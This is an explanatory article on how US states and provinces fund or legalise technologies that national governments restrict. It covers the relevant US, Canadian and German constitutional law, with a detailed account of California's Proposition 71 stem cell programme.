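# When States Fund What the National Government Restricts: Stem Cells, Cannabis, Gene Editing and AI

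## Counter-funding and the kinds of national restriction

In November 2004, 59 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. Its main purpose was to support work on human embryonic stem cells (hESC), which scientists take from an early embryo and which can become any cell type in the body. The US government paid for little of this work.

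Counter-funding is when a state or province puts its own money into a technology that the national government restricts or declines to fund. The *California Stem Cell Research and Cures Initiative*, the text of Proposition 71 that went before voters, cited a "critical funding gap" in federal support and gave priority to research that was unlikely to get enough federal money in time. It also set up the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to award the grants.

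Californians will vote on a similar idea in March 2028. KQED's *$7.5B California Science Agency Plan Free From Trump's Influence* (2026) describes a bond measure to pay for a new state agency that would support public health, climate science, agriculture and other fields. This is a looser case of counter-funding because it responds to a complaint that federal science funding in general has become unpredictable, rather than to a federal restriction on one technology.

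### What a state or province controls

California could do this because the United States is a federation. Saunders's *The Division of Powers in Federations* defines a federation as a country with at least two levels of government, each with some constitutionally protected autonomy. The lower level (states in Australia and India, provinces in Canada, cantons in Switzerland) does not normally need the national government's approval to use its powers.

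Kincaid (2005) counted 25 federal countries in *Comparative Observations*. Their states are usually responsible for education, land-use planning, highways, health care and public safety, and they can tax, fine and regulate people directly. These powers are useful when a technology is disputed. Responsibility for education gives a state public universities, with laboratories and scientists on the state payroll. Land-use planning gives it a say over where a laboratory or farm can be located, and responsibility for public safety gives it police.

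Saunders notes that the division of tax powers usually leaves states with too little revenue for their own responsibilities, so the national government has to transfer money to them. A state that defies national policy on one technology may therefore still depend on national money for its schools and hospitals.

National law usually prevails over conflicting state law, but German state law prevails in certain areas, and an Indian state's law can prevail within that state if the president has assented to it. General criminal law belongs to the states in Australia but to the national parliament in Canada, so a Canadian province has no general criminal code of its own to relax. In the United States, Canada and Australia, each level of government carries out its own laws. German states administer a great deal of national law, which allows the national civil service to stay small. A German state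 that refused to help would therefore weaken a national rule more than an American state could, but it would also be refusing a job that the constitution gives it. Most of the evidence on counter-funding is American, and it applies to other federations only if these differences are taken into account.

### Three kinds of national restriction

A funding limit is a national rule that withholds national money from an activity but leaves it legal. American policy on hESC research was a funding limit. Johnson and Williams (2006), in *Stem Cell Research*, a briefing for Congress, trace it to two rules. The Dickey amendment, which Congress attached to a spending bill every year from fiscal 1997, barred federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroyed them. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal money for hESC research for the first time, but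 only for work on the 22 cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves) that already existed. CIRM's *Our History* therefore overstates the gap California filled when it claims that no federal funding for this type of research existed in 2004.

Neither rule applied to research done without federal money. State universities, nonprofit laboratories and companies were free to do the research except in states that prohibited it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *states applaud new stem cell funding* (2009). Opponents in Congress tried and failed to ban the research outright, according to the journalist Christine Vestal, who surveyed the states for Stateline.org in early 2008.

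A prohibition is a national law that makes an activity illegal, whoever pays for it. For example, the United States prohibits ibogaine, a psychedelic drug from an African shrub. The American Homefront Project (2025) reports that ibogaine is a Schedule I drug, the strictest class in federal law, and that using or possessing it is illegal.

A licensing rule allows the activity only with a permit or under set conditions. The United States regulates nuclear power this way. In November 2026 the chemical company Dow and the start-up X-energy got federal approval to build four advanced reactors in Texas, according to Inside Climate News' *Dow gets approval for four advanced nuclear reactors in Texas* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) announced the agency's third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, and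 its first in almost six decades for a high-temperature, gas-cooled reactor. How strict a licensing rule is depends on how often the agency grants approval, and a rule under which it never does is effectively a prohibition.

Whether an activity is legal and whether the national government pays for it are separate matters. Research on hESC was legal but mostly went without federal money. Ibogaine, a psychedelic, is illegal, yet in April 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to ease research on psychedelics, with at least $50 million to support state investments, The Texas Tribune reported.

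The kind of restriction can also change. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved cannabis products under a state medical licence from Schedule I to the less strict Schedule III. By late October the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had begun approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Other cannabis remained in Schedule I while a hearing continued, and the DEA did not file its final brief in that hearing until November (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*).

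### What a state needs to keep the activity going

A state needs only money to support research that the national government restricts just by limiting its own funding. New Jersey passed a law in January 2004 that permitted hESC research. Johnson and Williams saw no contradiction between this law and the Bush policy, because the policy only limited federal funding. Federal officials had no rule to enforce against a New Jersey scientist who used state money to work on a new cell line.

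Under a national prohibition, a state also needs the national government not to enforce the ban, which state funding cannot secure. Federal agents can arrest the people the state pays or licenses, and a strict administration can replace a lenient one.

Texas has found a lawful but expensive way to fund work on a prohibited drug. In 2025 the legislature put $50 million into clinical trials of ibogaine, with the aim of winning approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that would still decide whether companies could sell the drug. A company that wanted the money had to match it, establish itself in Texas, present a plan for FDA approval and promise the state 20 percent of future revenue from the drug. The Texas Tribune reported that no bidder met the state's standards, and at the end of March 2026 the state's leaders announced that they would run the programme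 with Texas medical researchers instead. Katharine Neill Harris, a drug policy fellow at Rice University, thought the terms demanding for such risky research and estimated that the whole effort would probably cost much more than $100 million.

When the national government requires a permit, state funding cannot replace it. Texas, for example, could pay the full cost of Dow's reactors but could not authorise any of them.

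People often call state action of this sort circumvention. Circumvention is state action that sustains an activity that national policy meant to stop or slow, whether or not the state action is lawful. It only partly overlaps with counter-funding. A state that legalises a banned drug but spends nothing on it is circumventing national policy without counter-funding. Texas is counter-funding ibogaine, but it is taking the drug through federally approved channels with a president's encouragement, so it is hard to see what it is circumventing.

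Proposition 71 is harder to place. Hall (2004), in *Long Road Ahead for Stem Cell Initiative*, called it an "ambitious attempt to circumvent" the Bush policy, and added that even some promoters of the research saw a dangerous precedent in leaving the system of federally financed science. Whether the word fits depends on what the policy was for. If the aim was to keep federal taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, California's money left that aim untouched. If the aim was to have fewer embryos destroyed, California's money worked against it, and did so quite legally. Bush argued that the research itself was immoral, which suggests the wider aim, but the rule Bush chose could secure only the narrower one. (The same goes for any proposed restriction: until its supporters have said what it is meant to stop, there is no way to tell whether it has held.)

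### Four responses

A state can fund an activity that the national government restricts, legalise it, or decline to help enforce the restriction. It can also follow national policy, or choose stricter regulation, meaning state rules that restrict a technology more than national policy does.

Vestal's survey found all of these at the same time for hESC research. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin were funding it. Iowa, Massachusetts and Missouri had made it legal without offering money. Arkansas, Indiana, Louisiana, Michigan, North Dakota and South Dakota had restricted it. The other 34 states had broadly gone along, though nearly every state had debated the question bitterly.

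The same response has different effects under different restrictions.

| What the state does | Under a funding limit | Under a prohibition | Under a licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the activity | The activity continues lawfully while the money lasts | Recipients risk national penalties unless they keep to permitted research | The money helps applicants but does not replace the permit |
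| Legalises it or declines to help enforce | Researchers and investors gain reassurance | State penalties and state police drop out; national ones remain | The activity still needs a national permit |
| Goes along | Private money carries on alone | The activity is illegal at both levels | National conditions apply |
| Regulates more strictly | A state ban can outlaw what national law allows | The state can add penalties of its own | The state can add conditions, unless national law displaces them |

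California's 2002 law is an example of reassurance, since it allowed nothing that state law had previously forbidden. Johnson and Williams say it comforted researchers and sponsors who had hesitated to invest since the Bush policy took effect. The law cost the state nothing, but they note reports that it drew several prominent scientists from other states.

The threat of a strict state law can also push research money elsewhere. The Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City had an endowment of $2 billion and could get by without federal grants. But when Missouri legislators proposed to make some of its research a crime, the institute stopped hiring, delayed a $300 million expansion and gave $6 million to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute. The governor of Illinois wrote to Missouri's scientists inviting them to move. For a laboratory with its own money, the danger of a state ban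 mattered far more than the federal funding limit.

A state can do several of these things at once. Proposition 71 paid for hESC research and barred the use of its bond money for human reproductive cloning, which means making a cloned embryo to produce a child. A 2005 Indiana law banned cloning for both research and reproduction and created a centre for adult stem cell research, but gave the centre no money. The Texas Tribune (2025) pointed out that Texas was investing in ibogaine as it prepared to crack down on recreational cannabis.

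A state's governor and legislature may also disagree with each other. In 2005, Governor Mitt Romney of Massachusetts vetoed a bill that permitted hESC research and cloning for research, and within days the legislature overrode the veto by 112 votes to 42 in the House and 35 to 2 in the Senate. It is therefore risky to label a state as loose or strict in general.

### The order in which to judge a restriction

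The two questions that matter most to someone considering a proposed national restriction are whether it will hold and whether states more often loosen or tighten such restrictions. The answer to the second doesn't settle the first, because one willing state can be enough to keep an activity going. In 2008, seven states paid for hESC research and six restricted it. But one of the seven was California, whose $3 billion far exceeded the $10 million New Jersey had started with, and a scientist in Michigan could move to California.

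The direction in which states lean still matters, because it indicates where the national government can expect allies and what rules people will live under if it does nothing. Mintrom (2009), in *Competitive Federalism and the Governance of Controversial Science*, found that federal handling of stem cell research had produced a "patchwork of state funding and regulatory regimes", and expected other disputed sciences to raise the same problem. A patchwork also has drawbacks for those who favour restriction. Johnson and Williams record a worry that research under separate state programmes would escape proper ethical oversight.

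The first question is what kind of restriction applies, because that determines whether a state needs money, forbearance or a permit. The second is whether the state has the legal power to act, since a state that cannot act needs no budget. The third is where the money would come from and whether it would last beyond one legislature or governor. The fourth is how that money compares with what the national government withdrew, since a large sum can still replace only a small part of the loss, or pay for work that would have gone ahead anyway. The last is which way other states are moving, because the earlier answers show how much one state could do alone and therefore how much the others' decisions matter.

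## Checking what a state may lawfully do

A state that wants to keep a restricted activity going, or to restrict it further, faces four legal questions. In the United States, the answers come mostly from cases about cannabis, radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting, but judges apply the same rules to any technology. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions irrelevant.

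### Does the rule bind only national money?

The check starts with the wording of the restriction. Under the Spending Clause of the US Constitution, Congress decides what federal money may pay for. The Congressional Research Service's legal briefing *Funding Conditions* (2021) describes two ways to use this power. Congress can restrict how recipients spend federal money, and it can also regulate their conduct in exchange for the money.

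A funding limit and a spending condition can look much alike. "No federal money may pay for this experiment" is a funding limit, and a university can still run the experiment on state money. A spending condition is a requirement that a state or institution must meet to receive national money, such as "No university that runs this experiment may receive federal money." To keep the experiment going under that condition, a state would have to replace every federal grant the university held, including grants for other work such as cancer research.

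In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the leading case on funding limits, the Supreme Court upheld federal regulations that barred clinics from counselling women about abortion within projects supported by federal family planning grants. It did so partly because a clinic could still offer that counselling with other money if it kept the work separate from the federal project. A laboratory with mixed funding may likewise have to show who paid for its equipment and staff.

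If the national rule only limits national funding, as the 2001 stem cell policy did, a state needs no further permission to pay for the work. Other laws governing the work, such as those protecting patients in trials, still apply.

### Can a state legalise what national law prohibits?

A state can remove its own penalties but not the national ones. The case that settled this for cannabis arose in California, where voters in 1996 exempted patients from state prosecution if they grew or possessed marijuana on a doctor's recommendation. In August 2002 county deputies and DEA agents came to the home of Diane Monson, one such patient, who was growing six plants. The deputies concluded that the plants were lawful under California law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed them.

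Monson sued together with Angel Raich, whose doctor believed that going without cannabis could kill her. They accepted that Congress could regulate the drug trade, but argued that cannabis grown at home for a patient's own use and never sold was not part of the interstate commerce that the Constitution allows Congress to regulate.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the argument that Congress could not ban cannabis grown at home for medical use under state law. Justice John Paul Stevens relied on a 1942 case about a farmer, Roscoe Filburn, who sowed 23 acres of wheat when his federal quota was 11.1 and said the extra was for his own farm. One farmer's surplus hardly affects the price of wheat, but the surpluses of many farmers do. Congress could therefore regulate home-grown crops if it had a rational basis for thinking that, taken together,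 they would affect the national market. Stevens thought it obvious that some of California's medical cannabis would end up with recreational users. It made no difference that state law permitted the plants, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that states should be free to experiment with such policies. The majority's reasoning has a limit. In United States v. Lopez (1995), the Court had struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. That argument would rarely protect a technology that companies buy and sell. A scientist working unpaid on something with no market would have a better argument, though Monson wasn't selling anything either and still lost.

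The Court left California's law in place. State prosecutors still could not charge Monson under the provisions from which California had exempted her, but federal agents could arrest her. Enforcing the federal law was a political choice, and federal officials have mostly chosen not to do so for cannabis.

### Must the state help enforce the national rule?

Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress can make an activity a federal crime, but it cannot order a state to ban the activity or to enforce the federal ban. The U.S. Supreme Court explains the rule most fully in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), which builds on two earlier cases.

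New York v. United States (1992) concerned a law that required states, in some circumstances, either to regulate low-level radioactive waste as Congress instructed or to take ownership of it. The Court held that Congress could not give states that kind of instruction because the Constitution lets it regulate individuals, not states. Printz v. United States (1997) applied the same principle to a federal law that required police officers to run background checks on prospective handgun buyers, even though the task was routine.

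Murphy tested the rule against a subtler kind of law, one that forbade most states to authorise sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal crime. This spared the federal government from having to arrest gamblers and let it leave much of the enforcement to civil suits by sports leagues. New Jersey legalised betting at casinos and racetracks in 2012 and lost in court. In 2014 it tried again by repealing parts of its old ban. The leagues argued that Congress had only prohibited New Jersey from doing something and had not ordered it to do anything.

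Justice Samuel Alito, whose opinion on this point had the support of seven justices, called the distinction between ordering a legislature to pass a ban and ordering it not to repeal one "empty". Both orders control the legislature equally. The Court threw out the whole federal law, including the parts that applied to private businesses, because it did not think Congress would have wanted those parts on their own.

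Alito gave three reasons for the rule. Dividing power between governments protects individual liberty. Voters can tell whom to blame for a regulation when the government that wants it also imposes it. And Congress has to weigh the cost of its programmes if it can't pass that cost to the states. The last reason is the most practical for anyone designing a national restriction, because a ban that depends on state police has no budget of its own.

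The anti-commandeering rule does not apply when Congress regulates an activity in which both states and private parties engage. In Reno v. Condon (2000), the Court upheld limits on disclosing drivers' personal information because they bound state agencies and private businesses alike. The rule therefore does not exempt a state university laboratory from a ban that covers all laboratories.

The rule does not allow a state to obstruct federal officers either. The county deputies at Monson's house were free not to help, but their view of California law could not stop federal agents from destroying her plants. Congress can also offer states a choice. For surface coal mining, a state could either run a programme that met federal standards or leave the job, and its cost, to the federal government.

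### Does national law displace the state's?

Preemption occurs when national law displaces state law on the same subject. It matters most to a state that wants to be stricter than national law, and it takes three forms.

In express preemption, Congress explicitly displaces state law in the statute itself. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from enacting or enforcing laws on the airlines' rates, routes or services, so that states could not undo the deregulation.

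Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for state law. In Arizona v. United States (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law on registering foreign nationals barred any state registration rules, even ones that matched the federal standards.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two kinds of conflict preemption: "impossibility" preemption, when nobody can comply with both state and federal law, and "obstacle" preemption, when the state law gets in the way of what Congress set out to do. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), federal law barred generic drug makers from changing the approved label, while a state's injury law in effect required a stronger warning, and the federal law prevailed. A later edition of *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) states that courts can find compliance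 impossible even if a company could avoid the conflict by no longer selling the product.

A federal statute may set a minimum standard that states can exceed (a floor) or a maximum that they cannot (a ceiling). ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since it displaces weaker state pollution standards but allows stronger ones. Duke University (2022) explains that Congress usually creates a floor by pairing a preemption clause with a savings clause, which preserves stricter state laws. Congress can also give a provision an expiry date. If the statute is unclear, judges must decide whether Congress wanted a minimum or a uniform rule, and a company that dislikes a strict state law has an incentive to argue for a uniform rule.

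Every form of preemption needs a federal law that restricts private parties or gives them rights. The sports betting law failed as preemption because the provision New Jersey challenged only gave orders to states. That provision did not forbid private parties to take bets, and nothing in the law gave them a federal right to do so.

Congress therefore has more power over strict states than over lenient ones. It can stop a state from banning an activity by giving companies a federal right to do it, but it can't make a state ban anything. If a lenient state repeals its own penalties, Congress must rely on federal officers to enforce a national ban or offer the state money to restore the penalties.

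A limit on federal funding does not give laboratories a right to do the research it excludes, so some states could restrict hESC research while others paid for it.

### How the national government can reply

The national government can respond to a lenient state most directly by having federal officers enforce the law themselves. They don't need the state's consent, but they must find the activity and have enough people to stop it. This is much easier when the activity requires a few large, expensive sites than when thousands of people can do it at home. Federal officers would need little help from state police to enforce a ban on building a particular kind of reactor, but a great deal to enforce one on growing a plant.

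Congress can also offer states money on terms that it could not impose by command. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* (2006) describes the result as a seemingly easy way around the limits on direct federal regulation of states. A spending condition could therefore reward a state for keeping a ban that, under Murphy, Congress cannot order it to keep.

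Conditions on federal grants also have limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius*, a condition must relate to the programme the money supports. In NFIB v. Sebelius (2012), the Supreme Court considered Congress's threat to withdraw all Medicaid funds from any state that did not join an expansion of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Court found the threat coercive and removed it, which made the expansion voluntary.

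The highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget, while Medicaid funding made up more than a tenth of a typical state's. The Court has not said how large a share makes a funding condition coercive. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* adds that the terms must be clear, that the recipient must accept them knowingly and voluntarily, and that the condition must not violate another part of the Constitution.

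Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress to attach new conditions to grants. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, describes a case in which the Department of Transportation told grant recipients that they must cooperate with immigration enforcement. States sued, and in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the conditions were unlawful because the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause. Other courts do not have to follow this trial court's decision. A state may also give way without waiting for a ruling, since a two-year delay in receiving a grant can do nearly as much damage as losing it.

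Lawsuits are a third response, and companies can bring them as well as the Justice Department. They work best against states that regulate more strictly than the national government does. A state that spends its own money on lawful research gives the national government very little to sue over. A plaintiff challenging a strict state law can argue preemption if there is a federal law to rely on. Without one, the usual argument is the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden interstate trade even where Congress has not acted.

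Bullock considers this a weak argument against most safety laws. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Court indicated that a state law will generally survive unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses. Challengers prefer Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), which allows a court to reject a law whose burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, the Court struck down an Arizona rule that required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. But the only benefit at issue was to the state's growers, and the Court explicitly distinguished safety laws.

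Congress's strongest reply is to pass new legislation. It can turn a funding limit into a prohibition or put a ceiling on state rules. It can also let states regulate an activity only if they meet federal standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) points out. But bills are hard to pass, and Bullock notes that even those with a president's support rarely become law.

A president who cannot get a bill through Congress may sign an executive order instead. An executive order instructs the executive branch and cannot displace state law on its own. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution does not give the president the power to displace state AI regulation and that Congress has not delegated it.

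An executive order can direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and agencies to review their grants, as the December 2025 order on state AI laws did. A federal agency's regulations can displace state law, but generally only if Congress has authorised the agency to make them and to override the states. The Justice Department's decision to reclassify some cannabis products had legal force because the drug statute lets the attorney general move substances between schedules. It therefore helps to check which statute authorises an executive action.

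### One technology under two restrictions

Suppose companies are developing brain implants to improve the memory of healthy people, and Congress objects. The fictional state of Jefferson wants the work to continue and sets aside $200 million for it.

Congress first bars the use of federal money for research on these implants. This limit applies only to federal money, so Jefferson can pay its state university to do the research, provided the university keeps the project separate from its federal grants. Jefferson does not have to legalise anything, because the research was never illegal, and its police have no federal ban to enforce. The funding limit doesn't displace Jefferson's programme, and because it gives researchers no right to do the work, it doesn't displace a neighbouring state's ban either. The university still needs whatever permission federal law requires for trials of medical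 devices.

The limit would therefore keep federal taxpayers from paying for the implants. To stop the research, Congress would need a stronger measure, such as refusing all federal research money to any university that worked on the implants. Jefferson's $200 million would then probably be small compared with what its university could lose.

Now suppose that Congress instead makes it a crime to develop or fit the implants. The ban would apply to the university as much as to a private company, whoever funds the work, so the $200 million would not protect the researchers. Jefferson could repeal any state ban of its own, but after Raich its researchers would still be committing a federal crime. They could argue that all the work took place inside the state, but this would very likely fail because people would buy and sell the implants across the country.

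Jefferson's police could refuse to help with the investigation, and Congress could not order the legislature to pass a matching ban. A neighbouring state could probably add its own penalties unless Congress had made the federal penalties exclusive.

Jefferson's best chance would be that the national government chose not to enforce the law. But only a few hospitals could perform the surgery, and federal agents could visit them all in a week. State police did much to weaken the ban on cannabis by refusing to help enforce it, but the same refusal would achieve little here.

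### Canada and Germany

Canada's constitution gives Parliament power over criminal law, and gives the provinces power over hospitals, property and civil rights, and local matters. As Ogbogu explains in *The Assisted Human Reproduction Act Reference*, the constitution doesn't assign health to either level, so both legislate on it and then dispute the boundary between their powers.

Ogbogu discusses the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010). The 2004 Act banned some practices outright, including human cloning, and allowed others, such as manipulating embryos, only under a federal licence. Quebec accepted the ban on cloning but challenged much of the rest. Four judges would have upheld all the challenged sections as criminal law. Four others would have struck them all down, reasoning that a criminal law must suppress a real evil and that a wish for national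 standards was not enough. Justice Thomas Cromwell cast the deciding vote and upheld only some of the sections. The Court struck down the federal licensing of embryo work and of the premises where it took place, leaving those matters to the provinces.

Canada's Parliament may find it easier to ban a technique than to license it, whereas the US Congress can usually do either. A Canadian province can also be stricter than national law. In 2018 federal law made it a crime to grow more than four cannabis plants at home, and Quebec banned growing even one. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld Quebec's ban in *Murray-Hall v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2023). Federal law did not punish people for growing up to four plants, but it gave them no right to grow any.

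Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, leaves its states less room. Article 74 lists subjects on which both the national parliament and the states may legislate, among them criminal law, support for research, assisted reproduction and the alteration of genetic information. Under Article 72, a state may legislate on these subjects only to the extent that the national parliament has not. For some of them, including research support and assisted reproduction, the parliament must show that the country needs a national rule. Once a complete national law is in place, a state can normally neither loosen nor tighten it. In a few areas, such as nature conservation and water management, a state may depart from national law, and the later law prevails.

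Germany has no equivalent of the anti-commandeering rule. Article 83 makes the states responsible for carrying out most national laws, and in nuclear energy a national minister can instruct state officials on individual decisions. If a state refuses to do its duty, Article 37 allows the national government to compel it, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber where state governments sit.

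## Raising and governing the money: stem cell research in California and other states

States could legally fund stem cell research that the federal government would not. They had to raise the money, keep later legislatures from taking it back, and choose who would distribute it. California protected its money so thoroughly that it could hardly correct its mistakes in choosing who distributed it. Even so, opponents delayed most of the money for almost three years.

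### What federal money could and could not pay for

In November 1998, scientists at the University of Wisconsin announced that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells from five-day-old embryos created for fertility treatment. Taking the cells out destroys the embryo, so people who regard an embryo as a human life object to it, whatever scientists do with the cells afterwards. But the cells can keep dividing in a dish for months or years, and a laboratory that receives some can study them without handling an embryo. Federal policy has depended on this difference between deriving a cell line and using one.

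The Dickey amendment, also called the Dickey-Wicker amendment, restricts federal funding for deriving stem cells from human embryos. Congress first attached it to a spending law in January 1996, and it would lapse if a later year's law left it out. Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* reproduces the text. It denies federal health money for creating embryos for research, and for research that destroys embryos or puts them at greater risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. It counts cloned embryos as embryos.

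In January 1999 the health department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, concluded that the amendment did not cover work on cells already taken from an embryo, because the cells cannot develop into an organism. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, could therefore pay scientists to use cell lines created with private money. NIH published guidelines for such grants in August 2000, but President Bush took office before the agency had awarded any, and the new administration put the process on hold.

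Bush's policy, announced on 9 August 2001, kept Rabb's distinction and added a cutoff. NIH (2001) explained that work on deriving the line must have begun before 9 p.m. Eastern time that evening. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the embryo also had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent and received no payment. The policy's moral justification depended on the cutoff, which ensured that no scientist could qualify for a federal grant by destroying another embryo.

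| Activity | Federal money, August 2001 to March 2009 | Federal money under the 2009 guidelines | State or private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an embryo for research | No | No | Yes, where state law allows |
| Deriving a new line from a surplus embryo | No | No | Yes, where state law allows |
| Studying a line from before the cutoff | Yes, if it met the consent rules | Yes, if it meets the consent rules | Yes |
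| Studying a newer line from a surplus embryo | No | Yes, if it meets the consent rules | Yes |

The White House counted more than 60 eligible lines, and NIH's registry at first listed 78. Many were unavailable or unsuitable, and the Congressional Research Service (2013) put the number scientists could use at 21. Those lines were made with 1990s techniques and were harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer ones, so the limit became more restrictive every year even though its terms stayed the same. In *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted* (2007), the stem cell scientist Carol Ware expected the approved lines to become only of historical interest.

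President Barack Obama revoked the Bush policy on 9 March 2009. NIH guidelines issued that July let scientists use federal money to study newer lines, and by January 2013 the registry held 200 lines. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells sued, arguing that using a line was part of the same research as destroying the embryo it came from, so the Dickey amendment barred federal funding for that use. A judge stopped the funding for a little over two weeks in 2010, but an appeals court sided with the government, and in January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

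The Dickey amendment remains in force, so a scientist who wants to derive a new embryonic stem cell line still needs state or private money, even though federal money can pay for almost all later research on the line.

### How Proposition 71 raised its money and protected it

Robert Klein, a real estate investor, was the chief author of Proposition 71, led the campaign for it and became the first chair of the agency it created. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine and Proposition 71* traces the measure to wealthy families whose children had conditions that cell therapy might one day treat. The Center, an advocacy group in Berkeley, supported stem cell research but opposed the measure. Stem cell research takes decades, and a legislature can cut promised funding in a bad budget year. Most of Proposition 71's unusual features make sense as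 protection against such cuts.

Proposition 71 funded stem cell research in California with $3 billion in general obligation bonds, which are loans that a state promises to repay out of its ordinary revenue. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2004)* gives the official estimate that repaying the bonds would cost about $6 billion with interest, or some $200 million a year for 30 years. The state could issue no more than $350 million of bonds in any one year. One vote therefore supplied about ten years of research money without a new tax, and it passed part of the bill to later taxpayers, who might benefit from the treatments. States usually borrow for things like bridges, which are still standing when the last payment falls due, but nobody could promise that a research grant would produce anything that lasted as long.

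Proposition 71 also wrote CIRM into the state constitution. The new article funds the agency without an annual vote and forbids the legislature and the governor to spend its money on anything else. It creates a right to conduct stem cell research, including research on cells from surplus or cloned embryos. That right protects scientists if a future California legislature wants a ban like those other states had passed, but it would not protect them from a ban by Congress.

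The statutory parts of the measure were almost as hard to change. The legislature could not amend them for three years. After that, amendments needed a 70 percent vote in both houses and the governor's signature, which the Center for Genetics and Society called a nearly impossible threshold. CIRM's staff were exempt from civil service rules, presumably so that the agency could hire scientists quickly and on competitive terms.

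Proposition 71 put a 29-member board in charge of California's stem cell agency. State officials and the chancellors of the University of California chose 27 of the members from groups the measure named: officers of universities and research institutes, biotechnology executives, and advocates for patients with particular diseases. Those 27 then elected a chair and a vice-chair. The board understood the science and felt some urgency about it, but many members worked for the institutions most likely to apply for grants.

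Only about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures, and even there it takes a lot of money. Klein's campaign reported collecting 1.1 million signatures and needed 598,105. Ballotpedia counts $24.3 million in contributions to the campaign, while the Center for Genetics and Society puts its spending at $35 million, almost half of it from venture capitalists.

### Lawsuits and the wait for the first grant

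After losing at the polls, taxpayer groups and an anti-abortion group sued, arguing that CIRM was too independent of the state government to spend public money lawfully and that its board members had conflicts of interest. They lost in a trial court in April 2006 and on appeal in February 2007, and the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007.

Litigation delayed California's first sale of stem cell bonds until October 2007, because investors are unwilling to buy a state's bonds while a court might still declare them invalid. In the meantime, the state's stem cell agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), relied on a start-up loan from the state of up to $3 million and on notes bought by philanthropists, who knew they would lose their money if the state lost the case. In July 2006, the day after President Bush vetoed a bill to widen federal funding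 for stem cell research, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger authorised a loan of $150 million to the agency from the state's general fund.

CIRM held its first board meeting in 2005 and made its first grants, for training young scientists, in April 2006. New Jersey had made its first grants a few months earlier, giving $5 million to 17 research teams.

| Event | Date | Months after the Bush announcement |
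|---|---|---|
| Californians approve Proposition 71 | November 2004 | 39 |
| New Jersey awards the first state grants for hESC research | December 2005 | 52 |
| CIRM awards its first grants | April 2006 | 56 |
| California sells its first stem cell bonds | October 2007 | 74 |
| Obama revokes the Bush policy | March 2009 | 91 |

The first state grant came four years and four months after the federal restriction, and California's first came four years and eight months after it. CIRM had bond money for only the last 17 of the 91 months that the Bush limit lasted.

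The lawsuits explain only part of the delay. More than three years passed before Californians voted, while supporters tried the legislature, wrote a measure and waited for a general election. Private donors acted faster, and a few laboratories carried on with their help. States may be slow to fill a federal gap even when they are able to, since they were legally free to fund this research from the first day, and several were rich, but they still took more than four years to award a grant.

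### Keeping state work apart from federal work

Once the state money arrived, scientists couldn't freely combine it with their federally funded resources. NIH then paid for 63 percent of all academic research, according to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*. Almost any university laboratory that could grow the cells therefore had something paid for by a federal grant, if only a microscope or part of a technician's salary. Federal money could not support work on an ineligible line, even indirectly, so scientists could not use that microscope to study one.

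NIH let universities study stem cell lines that were eligible for federal funding and lines that were not in the same building, if their accounts kept the costs separate. A laboratory bought a second set of incubators and freezers with state or private money, labelled them, and kept the newer, ineligible lines there. Technicians who handled both kinds of line recorded their hours on each, and the university charged the hours to different accounts. Federal grants also help to pay for a university's overhead, such as heating and lighting, but none of that money could go towards rooms where people worked on ineligible lines.

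The safest course was to build a second laboratory, and the Congressional Research Service reports that universities often did, with money that could have gone to research. In June 2007 CIRM put about $50 million into shared laboratories at 17 institutions, where scientists could work on any line without checking whether federal money had paid for the equipment. A year later it awarded $271 million towards larger buildings at 12 institutions. The two programmes together took more than a tenth of the bond money. Some of this spending would have been worthwhile anyway, since new buildings attract scientists, but the federal rule made much of it necessary.

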